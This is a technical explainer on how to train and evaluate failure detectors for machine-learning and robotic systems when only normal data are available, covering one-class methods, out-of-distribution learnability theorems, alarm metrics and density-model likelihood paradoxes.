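# Learning to detect failures without failure examples

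## Why are failures missing from training data, and why does that matter?

Failure detection is the task of recognising, while a system runs, that it has broken one of its stated requirements or is about to. The failure may be as small as a wrong label on an image or as serious as a robot arm striking a person. A monitor, or failure detector, runs beside the system and reads its inputs, outputs or internal signals. It raises an alarm to which the rest of the machine can respond, for instance by slowing a car down. Engineers can write some monitors by hand. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone, with a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. Such a rule is much harder to write for the raw pixels of a camera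 image, so engineers often train the monitors of learned systems from examples too.

Suppose a neural network reads road signs for a self-driving car. Its developers may have thousands of photographs that it reads correctly and logs of thousands of uneventful drives, but no recording of a drive on which a misread sign put the car in danger. The developers of a robot arm that learns by imitation have the same problem, because the demonstrations it copies show people completing the task. Developers would normally train a failure detector on labelled examples of both successes and failures, but in these cases they have no examples of failure.

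### Why failures go unrecorded

Failures are missing from training data partly because they are rare. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing its next 1,000 runs without a failure. As the system improves, its developers have to wait longer for failures to learn from.

Provoking failures on purpose is quicker, but it costs money and can be unsafe. Cao, Crandall and colleagues, in *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot*, call abnormal data from a real robot costly and risky to obtain, and add that some robots can safely supply only normal data, perhaps with a few carefully obtained exceptions. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, also warn that producing failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings. Where a laboratory can produce failures safely, the work may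 be manageable. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, cite an earlier project that gathered failures with a self-resetting robot and needed roughly 2,000 trajectories (recorded attempts), or about two hours. That is a modest effort for one task on one robot, but a serious one if every new task, gripper and room requires another collection.

More money would not solve the problem, because failures are too varied to list. Xu and colleagues show six ways one trained robot controller failed at the simple job of putting a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early in one attempt and late in another. In three others it ended up tilted upward, tilted downward or only slightly tilted, and in one the robot never picked it up. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, adds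 perception errors, bad plans, excessive contact force and small errors that accumulate over a long task.

Some failures are missing from training data even though they happened. Ye and colleagues find that robot datasets are strongly biased towards successful expert demonstrations, because collectors frequently discard failed and near-failed attempts or label them only coarsely. Even saved recordings may show little of the failure itself. In the robot experiments of *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the operator stopped a failing attempt early, so only 9 to 14% of its frames, about two seconds, came after the failure began. Better record-keeping would ease this shortage, but it wouldn't provide examples of failures that have never occurred.

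### What a two-class detector needs

An ordinary detector is a two-class classifier. Each training example consists of an input x and a label y, with y = 0 for a safe case and y = 1 for a failure. The classifier outputs p(x), an estimate of the probability that x is a failure, and a common training procedure makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −[ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

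The first term penalises a low p(x) on failures, and the second penalises a high p(x) on safe cases. If the training set contains no failures, y is always 0 and the first term vanishes. The loss then reaches its minimum of zero when p(x) = 0 for every possible input, so a detector that never raises an alarm is a perfect solution, and nothing in the data marks where safe operation ends.

A few examples of failure make it possible to train an ordinary classifier, but it may still miss failures unlike those examples. Such classifiers typically assume that similar points belong to the same class. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* that this assumption suits only the normal class. Anomalies need not resemble one another, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly. They tested this on three collections of small images with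 ten classes each. In each run, one class was normal and one of the other nine supplied the labelled anomalies for training. The test included all nine, so eight were new to the detector. Averaged over 90 such combinations, an ordinary classifier was vulnerable to the new anomalies when labels were few. Training on more kinds of anomaly helped. The classifier eventually caught up with methods designed for the problem on the two simpler collections, but not on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

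*Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) describes the same problem in factory inspection. A colour stain on leather looks very different from a fold or a cut, so training on stains may do little to help a detector find cuts. On images of tiles, a detector trained on normal samples plus ten known defects was worse at separating unseen defects from normal tiles than one trained on normal samples alone. But known defects were still useful, and both research groups got better results with detectors that used known anomalies as partial evidence and kept a separate description of the normal class, rather than treating the known failures as everything that can go wrong.

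### Anomalies, out-of-distribution inputs, failures and degradation

A developer without failure examples can still look for anything that differs from the normal data, though this approach has its own limits. Distinguishing four terms that people often confuse makes it easier to understand what such a search finds.

A failure is an outcome that breaks a requirement. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show an unaltered CIFAR-10 test photograph of a frog that a network labelled a ship. The network made this mistake even though the photograph resembled the training data and it labelled 93.7% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. According to *EqC* (2026), a paper on robot learning, robots also frequently fail in familiar set-ups because a contact slips, something blocks the view or control errors compound.

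A degradation regime is a band of operating conditions in which performance falls within stated limits. It describes the conditions as a whole, not any single input. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) set such bands for a road-sign classifier. Above 70% accuracy the car drives normally, between 40% and 70% it keeps to a limited top speed, and below 40% it hands over to a person or comes to a halt. A classifier trained on photographs from a foggy coast might read 60% of signs correctly in fog. That accuracy falls in the middle band, so the car should slow down in fog, even though a sign read correctly is not a failure and fog is neither unusual nor new to the classifier.

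An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Guérin and colleagues found no obvious place to draw the line where OOD begins when they brightened the CIFAR-10 pictures in three steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Even the mildest step changes the distribution, but at that step the network still labelled a brightened cat as a cat, its accuracy stayed above the 70% limit from the road-sign example, and the picture could pass for a snapshot taken in strong sun.

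An anomaly is a case that looks different from the normal data, whatever its source, and an anomaly score measures how different it is. Cao and colleagues gave a simulated maze robot a set of checkers, each of which tests one assumption behind the robot's design, such as that the camera has little noise or that the robot moves straight. The checkers are imperfect and sometimes report a violation under normal conditions. Such a reading is anomalous, but the robot can still drive as well as before and reach its charger.

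Safety engineers use another boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is designed for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that performance may drop outside this domain without necessarily creating a safety issue.

### Four data situations

Some developers who lack a full set of failures have only normal data. They can train a one-class detector, which learns from those data and flags whatever departs from them. Guérin and colleagues treat neural network monitoring as a one-class problem, and Xu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues do the same for robots.

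Many developers also keep runs that nobody has reviewed, so they have unlabelled data as well as normal data. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, calls this case positive-unlabelled learning (the "positive" examples are the normal ones). The unlabelled runs can cover conditions that the reviewed ones missed, but some of them may be failures. Every method that Ruff and colleagues compared got worse as they mixed more anomalies into the unlabelled part of the training data.

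Factories often have normal data plus a handful of failures. In *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test for this situation from 3D scans of screws, washers and other machine parts, with five types of defect collected from production lines. The detector trains on normal parts and a few examples of some defect types, then must find the types that were not in its training data. The robot experiments in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* had at most 11 recorded failures for training in a task with a stove and 14 in a task with cups. Normal data were also scarce, with eight successful attempts per task.

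Developers can also create artificial failures to use alongside normal data. Vardal and colleagues add haze and blur to photographs of road signs and record how far the classifier's accuracy drops. Liang and colleagues supplement their few real defects by digitally deforming scans of sound parts. Developers can produce a practically unlimited number of artificial failures this way, but these may not resemble real ones. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that assumptions about the distribution of anomalies are critical to a detector but often stay implicit. Artificial failures at least let others inspect those assumptions.

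A paper's terminology is a poor guide to which situation it addresses. Guérin and colleagues call training on normal data alone "unsupervised". Ruff and colleagues point out that other researchers call it "semi-supervised", a term that also covers training with a few labelled anomalies.

### Measuring a monitor

Two error rates describe a monitor at a given alarm threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of failures that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold on an anomaly score generally buys fewer misses at the price of more false alarms. Balanced accuracy averages the two kinds of success:

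balanced accuracy = ½ [ (1 − miss rate) + (1 − false alarm rate) ]

Plain accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If one run in 1,000 fails, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold, although a detector still needs one to raise alarms. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every failure scores higher than every safe case.

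Safe runs alone are enough to estimate the false alarm rate, but the other three measures require failures, at least for testing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly notes that a guarantee on detection would require both successful and unsuccessful runs to calibrate the detector. A few failures give only a loose estimate. The physical-robot result in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* is an AUROC of 0.84 with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00, which is compatible with either a mediocre or a flawless monitor. The false alarm rate was 13%, but in a task with eight successful attempts, one false alarm changes the task's rate by 12.5 percentage points.

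Neither error rate depends on how often the system fails, and that frequency matters as soon as someone has to answer the alarms. Suppose that one run in 1,000 fails, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 100,000 runs the expected counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
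| All runs | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The monitor's balanced accuracy is 92.5%, but only 90 of its 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. Whether 4,995 false alarms are tolerable depends on the response to each one. They would do little harm if a car only slowed down each time, but they would be too many if a factory had to call out an engineer.

Catching more failures would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught all 100 failures at the same false alarm rate, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At a false alarm rate of 1%, about 8% of alarms are real, but the share reaches half only at a rate of about 0.09%. A test set with many failures can hide this problem. With 11 failed and 8 successful attempts, as in the stove task, the original detection rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 5% would make about 96% of alarms real.

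## What can normal examples alone reveal about failures?

Normal data show how often each kind of input occurs in safe operation, but not which inputs occur in failures. Which inputs should raise an alarm depends on both. We can see what a developer loses without failure examples by first considering one who knows both distributions exactly.

### The best test when both distributions are known

Let f₀(x) be the density of safe cases at the input x, which measures how thickly they cluster there, and let f₁(x) be the density of failures. The best monitor computes the likelihood ratio

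Λ(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no other test with the same false alarm rate misses fewer failures. The argument is about spending a budget. Flagging a small region around x costs false alarms in proportion to f₀(x) and catches failures in proportion to f₁(x). A developer with a fixed allowance of false alarms should therefore spend it where each one buys the most failures.

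Normal data give an estimate of f₀ but none of f₁. The usual response is to flag inputs where f₀ is low, because safe cases seldom occur there. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, point out that this is the same as flagging high 1/f₀, which is proportional to Λ only if f₁ is constant, meaning that failures are spread evenly over the possible inputs. The rankings by 1/f₀ and Λ can also happen to agree when f₁ is not constant, for instance when failures scatter around the same centre as the safe cases but more widely. The developer cannot tell from normal data whether the rankings agree.

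The meaning of "evenly" depends on how the inputs are measured. Suppose an engineer replaces each sensor reading with its percentile among normal readings. The normal data are now spread uniformly from 0 to 100, so no region has low density, even though no information has been lost. Λ stays the same because the rescaling stretches both densities by the same factor. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, handle this by defining density relative to a reference measure µ, a distribution that fixes what "evenly" means. Their detector flags every x where h(x), the density of normal data relative to µ, is at most a chosen level ρ. They conclude that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ", and observe that many popular methods implicitly take µ to be uniform.

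They also show that such a detector is an ordinary two-class classifier in disguise. Give the normal data one label, draw artificial points from µ and give them the other, and weight the two groups 1 to ρ. The probability that a point at x is normal is then

h(x) / (h(x) + ρ),

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. The detector is the best possible one for failures that follow µ. A developer can choose µ deliberately, which is one way to understand training on artificially degraded data.

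One-class detectors that never estimate a density make the same kind of assumption. Take any positive anomaly score s(x) with a finite average on normal data, whose density is f₀(x). If failures had a density proportional to s(x)·f₀(x), their likelihood ratio to normal data would be proportional to s(x), and no other score would rank inputs better. Choosing a score therefore means assuming some family of failures, even if the developer hasn't considered which.

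### A worked example

Suppose a sensor reading in safe operation follows N(0, 1), the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A one-class detector flags readings beyond ±1.96, where the density is lowest, which gives a 5% false alarm rate. Flagging only readings within ±0.063 of zero would give the same rate. For four kinds of failure, the table compares both rules with the best test that has the same false alarm rate.

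| Distribution of failures | Caught by flagging beyond ±1.96 | Caught by flagging within ±0.063 | Caught by the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even between −10 and 10 | 80% | 0.6% | 80% |
| N(3, 1) | 85% | 0.06% | 91% |
| N(0, 0.5²) | under 0.01% | 10% | 10% |
| N(0, 0.01²) | practically 0% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The low-density rule is the best test when failures are spread evenly, as the theory predicts. When failures follow N(3, 1), it loses six percentage points because half its false alarms fall on the negative side, where these failures almost never occur. That loss is modest, given that the rule can also catch failures around −3.

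Failures from N(0, 0.5²) tend to be closer to the centre than safe readings, so the low-density rule misses almost all of them. Moving the threshold far enough to catch half of these failures would also flag 74% of safe readings. The rule's AUROC is about 0.30, well below chance. Even the best test does poorly, because the likelihood ratio, 2·exp(−1.5x²), never exceeds 2, so no test can flag failures at more than twice the rate at which it flags safe readings.

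The last row is more troubling for a developer. It could describe a stuck sensor that keeps reporting its usual average. These failures are easy to catch, since the likelihood ratio reaches 100, but the low-density rule misses them because it flags only values that are rare in normal data.

*GradPCA* (2025) includes a "no free lunch" theorem stating that for any OOD detector and any distribution of normal data, some other distribution exists on which the detector does no better than random guessing. The theorem is weak on its own, because that other distribution could consist of failures that look exactly like safe cases, which no monitor reading the same inputs could catch. The stuck sensor is a better reason for concern, because a different detector would have caught it.

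Compressing an input into one anomaly score can also hide failures. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a 2021 theorem by Zhang and colleagues: if a score gives the same value to different inputs often enough, some other distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the normal data. In the example, the score is the distance from zero. A fault that turned every negative reading positive would leave all the distances unchanged, so the detector would flag 5% of failures and 5% of safe readings, and no other threshold could separate the two.

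### Adding unlabelled operating data

A developer who has logs that nobody has reviewed can do better, provided that some of the logged cases are failures. Let π be the unknown share of failures. The density of the log is a mixture,

f_log(x) = (1 − π) f₀(x) + π f₁(x),

and dividing by f₀(x) gives

f_log(x) / f₀(x) = (1 − π) + π Λ(x).

As long as π is above zero, the right-hand side increases with Λ, so the ratio of the log's density to the normal density ranks inputs exactly as the ideal test does. Scott and Blanchard use this by training a classifier to tell the normal data from the log, with a limit on its false alarm rate. The developer doesn't need to know π or which logged cases failed. A single failure in the middle of the normal data looks safe, but many such failures make the log denser there than safe operation alone would.

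The experiments used standard classification data sets, with one class treated as normal and the other's labels hidden. Two detectors used the same kind of density estimate, but only one of them used the unlabelled data. On a set called banana, where the two classes hardly overlap, the unlabelled data raised AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.93. On splice, where the classes overlap heavily, the low-density detector, which didn't use the unlabelled data, scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the other scored 0.95. In both sets, half the unlabelled examples came from the hidden class. On a third set, where 10% did, the unlabelled data raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.89.

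Most systems worth monitoring fail far less often than that. Suppose failures again follow N(0, 0.5²). If they make up 20% of the log, 6% of logged readings fall within ±0.063 of zero, compared with 5% of normal ones. Among 10,000 readings, that is about 600 where safe operation would produce 500, which is a clear excess. If failures make up 1% of the log, the share is 5.05%, and the developer would need about 1.7 million readings before the excess reached three standard errors. Scott and Blanchard's general bound also loosens as failures become rarer, because errors in separating the log from the normal data are divided by π, the fraction of failures in the log, when they carry over to the miss rate.

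If the log contains no failures, the classifier has two identical distributions to separate, and its alarms may be arbitrary. Scott and Blanchard suggest mixing a small proportion of evenly spread artificial points into the log. If there are enough real failures, they outweigh the artificial points. Otherwise, the method defaults to flagging points in low-density regions.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on how often the system fails. Suppose a detector flags a share a of normal cases and a share m of logged ones. Even if it catches every failure, m can be at most (1 − π)a + π, so

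π ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a).

If a detector flags 5% of normal runs and 12% of logged runs, at least 7.4% of the logged runs are failures, before any allowance for sampling error. But this holds only if the normal runs are a representative sample of all safe runs. If the normal runs all took place in dry weather and the log includes rain, the detector may flag every rainy run, and the estimate will then count safe rainy runs as failures.

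Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, work out how much data is needed to learn from normal and unlabelled examples. In the easiest case, the normal data are a fair sample and some boundary in the chosen family perfectly separates normal cases from failures. A learner can then choose, from the boundaries that enclose every normal example, the one that encloses the fewest unlabelled examples. Reaching an error of ε this way takes roughly d/ε examples of each kind. Here d is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility defined as the largest number of points that its boundaries can split in every possible way.

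The guarantee is much weaker if no boundary in the family is perfect and π is unknown. The best possible guarantee is then that the learner's error will be at most about the best boundary's error multiplied by the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. If 1% of cases are failures, that ratio is 99. A best boundary that is wrong on 0.1% of cases therefore guarantees an error of at most about 9.9%, whereas a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 1%. Unreviewed logs are therefore much more useful to a developer who can estimate the failure rate some other way, such as by reviewing a random sample.

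### What "learnable" means

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study mathematically whether a better algorithm could detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from normal data alone, without a log. They consider a collection of possible situations, each pairing a distribution of normal inputs with a distribution of OOD inputs. The algorithm sees n normal examples from one of these pairs. Detection is learnable in that collection if, as n grows, a single algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error any detector in its family can achieve, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every pair.

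If the collection contains every possible pair of distributions, detection is provably not learnable for any family that offers a real choice of detectors. The obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that both distributions can produce. In the Gaussian example with failures from N(3, 1), the rule with the lowest total error flags readings above 1.5 if half of all cases are failures, but above about 3.03 if 1% are. The normal examples have the same distribution in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to determine which threshold is right.

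A developer can avoid this particular difficulty by fixing the false alarm rate instead of minimising total error. But Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for AUROC, which does not depend on how common failures are. In the same example, high readings should rank as most suspicious if failures come from N(3, 1), while readings near zero should if failures come from N(0, 0.5²), and normal data cannot determine which ranking is right.

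### When failures never look normal

Normal examples alone can be insufficient even if the normal and failure distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that no input can come from both. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a construction that shows why, and a simplified version follows. Suppose a machine reports one of 1,000 status codes. In safe operation 999 of them are equally common, and the remaining code appears only in failures. After 499 normal reports, at least 501 codes are still unseen. A monitor that flags every unseen code will catch the failure but also raise false alarms on at least half of safe reports. If it flags only some of them, it may miss the failure code. Ten thousand normal reports would solve the problem for this machine, but for any number of reports fixed in advance, there could be a machine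 with enough codes for the problem to recur.

Fang and colleagues prove that with disjoint supports, common neural network detectors can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but it helps little because the number is so large. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, can take about 10^7,398 forms. Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem gives a worst-case limit. If the number of normal examples is a third of the number of possible inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, where α is the share of inputs in use that are OOD. When α is below one third, no algorithm can guarantee a lower error than never raising an alarm.

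They also consider a more lenient definition. Uniform learnability requires a number of examples, fixed in advance, that suffices for every pair in the collection. With non-uniform learnability, the learner may keep collecting normal examples until it has enough for the distribution it happens to face. Disjoint supports are not enough even then, but further assumptions help:

| Assumption about safe and OOD inputs | Learnable if the learner decides when to stop? | Learnable with a number of examples fixed in advance? |
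|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| A gap of known width between them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region also has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Yes, if the normal region also has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports and a convex normal region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
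| As above, and normal data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If the learner knows the minimum gap between normal and OOD inputs, it can draw a ball of that radius around each normal example and flag whatever lies outside all the balls. No OOD input can fall inside a ball. The balls gradually cover the normal region, but this can be very slow. If the normal data filled a ten-dimensional cube ten times as wide as the gap, covering it would take at least 3.9 billion balls. Real measurements are often correlated and fill far less space, which is one reason such methods can work.

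A convex region contains every point between any two of its points. If a machine's safe speeds form a convex region, the machine is safe at every speed between any two safe speeds. An engineer may be able to check this from the design, but it is false for a machine with a resonance between two safe speeds.

The impossibility theorems concern guarantees, and a detector without a guarantee may still work well. Garov and Chaudhuri stress that in the theory, an adversary chooses the worst pair in the collection, which nobody does in practical tests, and that real data may have helpful properties the worst pairs lack. Fang and colleagues distinguish "far" problems from "near" ones. Telling CIFAR-10 photographs from handwritten digits is a far problem, where a gap between the distributions is plausible and theory supports detection. Separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs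 of other things, is a near problem, where the distributions may overlap and detection may not be learnable.

### Knowing the shape of safe operation

An engineer sometimes knows what form the safe limits take, but not their values. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical approach to this case. The detector uses every region of the permitted form that contains all the normal examples. Points that belong to all of these regions must be safe, and the detector flags everything else. If the assumption about the form is right, it never misses a failure, so its performance depends only on how many false alarms it raises.

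Suppose each of ten sensors has an unknown upper and lower limit, and operation is safe when all ten readings are within their limits. The safe region is then a box, and the method flags any set of readings outside the smallest box that contains the normal data. It flags a new safe set only if some sensor reads higher or lower than it did in all the normal data. After 1,999 independent normal sets of readings, the chance of that is at most 2 in 2,000 for each sensor, so it is at most 1% across all ten.

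Now suppose that safety depends on a trade-off between two sensor readings, such as load and temperature, and that the safe region is everything on one side of an unknown straight line. The points that must be safe form the smallest convex polygon containing the normal examples. If the normal data lie on a circle, almost every new safe reading falls outside this polygon, however many examples the developer collects. Enlarging the polygon is risky, because a straight line can separate any unseen point on the circle from all the examples, so that point could be a failure. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, note that almost no interesting family of regions, not even this two-dimensional one, can be learned from normal examples alone.

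The circle is a worst case, and Lee and colleagues show that fairly weak additional data can exclude such cases. Their learner also receives unlabelled samples from a reference distribution. Any set of conditions that is common in real operation, failures included, must also be reasonably common in the reference data. A reference set that is half real operating data and half anything else qualifies. With reference data that meets this requirement, every family of finite VC dimension becomes learnable. A developer might be able to use logs from a whole fleet to monitor one machine, as long as the logs include the conditions in which that machine fails.

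Even knowing which conditions a system will meet is not enough to test whether it will be safe if nobody has observed how it behaves in them. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves this with two systems that behave identically in every condition covered by the baseline data, although only one meets its requirement in deployment. Such a pair exists whenever enough of the deployment conditions lie outside the baseline. Both systems produce the same baseline data, so a test that wrongly rejects the safe one 5% of the time also rejects the unsafe one only 5% of the time. For example, a developer who has recorded a car's behaviour only by day, but knows which roads it will drive at night, cannot test whether it will be safe at night without a justified assumption linking its behaviour by day to its behaviour at night.

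## How do detectors trained only on normal data score new inputs?

A one-class detector gives each new input an anomaly score, and the choice of score determines which failures the detector can catch. The score may be based on where the input lies relative to a boundary around the normal data, its density under a fitted model, how poorly a model reconstructs it, its distance from normal examples, or how uncertain a classifier is about it.

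### Boundary methods

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Using a kernel amounts to mapping each input x to a point φ(x) in a space that usually has many more dimensions. There the method fits a flat boundary, with direction w and offset ρ, that separates most of the n normal examples from the origin by the widest possible margin:

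minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each ξᵢ measures how far training example i falls outside the boundary. The developer chooses ν, which caps the share of training examples that can fall outside, so with ν = 0.05, at most 50 of 1,000 do. The anomaly score is ρ − w·φ(x), which is positive outside the boundary.

Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a sphere instead, with centre c and radius R:

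minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Support vector data description (SVDD) gives an input x the score ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R², where φ maps x into the kernel's feature space, and c and R are the center and radius of a sphere fitted around the normal data. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, under which similarity fades smoothly with distance, SVDD is equivalent to the one-class SVM. Both methods look for the places where the density of normal data drops below some level, without estimating the density everywhere. Menon and Williamson note in *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection* that accurate density estimation can take exponentially many examples, while a rough estimate may still locate such a boundary well.

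These methods work if the kernel measures similarity in a way that suits the problem. If the kernel is too narrow, the boundary fits tightly around individual training examples, and the detector flags new safe inputs. If it is too wide, the boundary also encloses the gaps between separate groups of normal data, where failures may lie. A developer without failure examples has little basis for choosing the width. Kernel methods also scale badly, because a full table of similarities between 100,000 examples has 10 billion entries.

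Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel with a neural network. Their method, Deep SVDD, trains the network's weights W to bring its outputs for normal inputs close to a centre c:

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

The second sum runs over the network's layers and keeps the weights small. The anomaly score is ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². The hope is that the network can bring normal inputs together only by extracting what they have in common, which a failure would lack.

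The network can also make the loss small by outputting the centre c for every input, in which case every failure scores zero. Ruff and colleagues prove that this "hypersphere collapse" can happen in at least two ways. If training can move the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero, which makes its output constant, and training can move the centre to that output. If the centre is fixed but a layer has a bias term (a constant added to the layer's output), the network can set that layer's other weights to zero and use the bias to produce c. The usual precautions are therefore to fix c near the network's initial outputs, remove all bias terms and avoid activation functions with an upper limit, since a unit stuck at its limit acts like a bias. Even then, the network can lower the loss by becoming less sensitive to anything that varies in safe operation, including a signal that would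 have revealed a fault.

Later researchers tried to make collapse unprofitable. Some added artificial anomalies, a penalty on outputs that vary too little, or a requirement that the network's output still contain enough information to reconstruct the input. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, use an invertible network, which cannot map two inputs to the same output, and minimise

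(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − ln |det J|

Here |det J| is the factor by which the network stretches volumes, which the design keeps the same for all inputs. Suppose the outputs have d dimensions and an average squared distance m from c, and the network multiplies those distances by t. The first term becomes t²m, which is smallest at t = 0. The second adds −d ln t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero. Their sum is smallest when the average squared distance is d/2, so the outputs do not collapse. In tests on images of industrial products, replacing the standard components of existing detectors with these networks consistently improved results. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) still list collapse as a weakness of Deep SVDD, and their remedy requires a few labelled anomalies.

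### Density models and the high-likelihood problem

The invertible network above is a special case of a normalizing flow, a type of density model. A density model learns p(x) by maximising the average log p(xᵢ) over the normal examples, and the anomaly score is −log p(x). A flow f maps inputs to points z that should follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

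The last term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. The score relies on the usual assumption that failures fall where normal data are sparse. It also relies on the model assigning low density to those regions, although the model has seen no examples from them.

This approach can fail on images because a model may assign a higher likelihood, or density, to unfamiliar images than to new ones like its training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported this unexpected result for a flow called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, that gap makes the density of a typical house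 number about 10^994 times as high. A flow trained on pictures of clothing similarly assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and two other types of density model had the same problem. Averaging five flows did not help. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

An image can have a very high density under a model and still be nothing like the normal data, because the probability of generating such an image depends on volume as well as density. For example, the density of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values is highest where all of them are zero, about 10^667 times as high as at a typical sample. Yet almost every sample lies about 55 units from that point, because the region near it has so little volume.

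Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it. A failing sensor's readings sit inside the normal distribution in the same way when they stay too close to the normal average. The researchers could also raise an image's likelihood by moving its pixels towards mid-grey.

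Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the problem through entropy H, which measures how spread out or complex a distribution is. If P is the normal distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p the model's density, then

average log p on P − average log p on Q = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. KL(P‖p) is zero for a perfect model, but the left-hand side is still negative whenever H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q‖p). Unfamiliar inputs then score as more normal, and a better density model would not change that. For example, if normal readings follow N(0, 1) and failures follow N(0, 0.5²), the terms sum to 0.318 − 0 + 0.726 − 1.419 = −0.375.

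Entropy may not be the whole explanation for real images. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites researchers who blame errors in the fitted models, and others who argue that the likelihood mostly reflects low-level features that many image collections share. The main remedies correct the score in different ways:

- A typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed one soon after reporting the problem. A variant checks whether f(x) lies at the expected distance from the centre.
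- A complexity correction compares the model's likelihood with the size of the image file after ordinary compression, so that simple images lose their advantage.
- A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second, "background" model, to cancel whatever the two have in common.
- An ensemble score penalises inputs on which several density models disagree.
- A dual threshold, which Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also checks an input's local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the modelled data vary around it. High likelihood with low dimension suggests a narrow peak that contains little probability.

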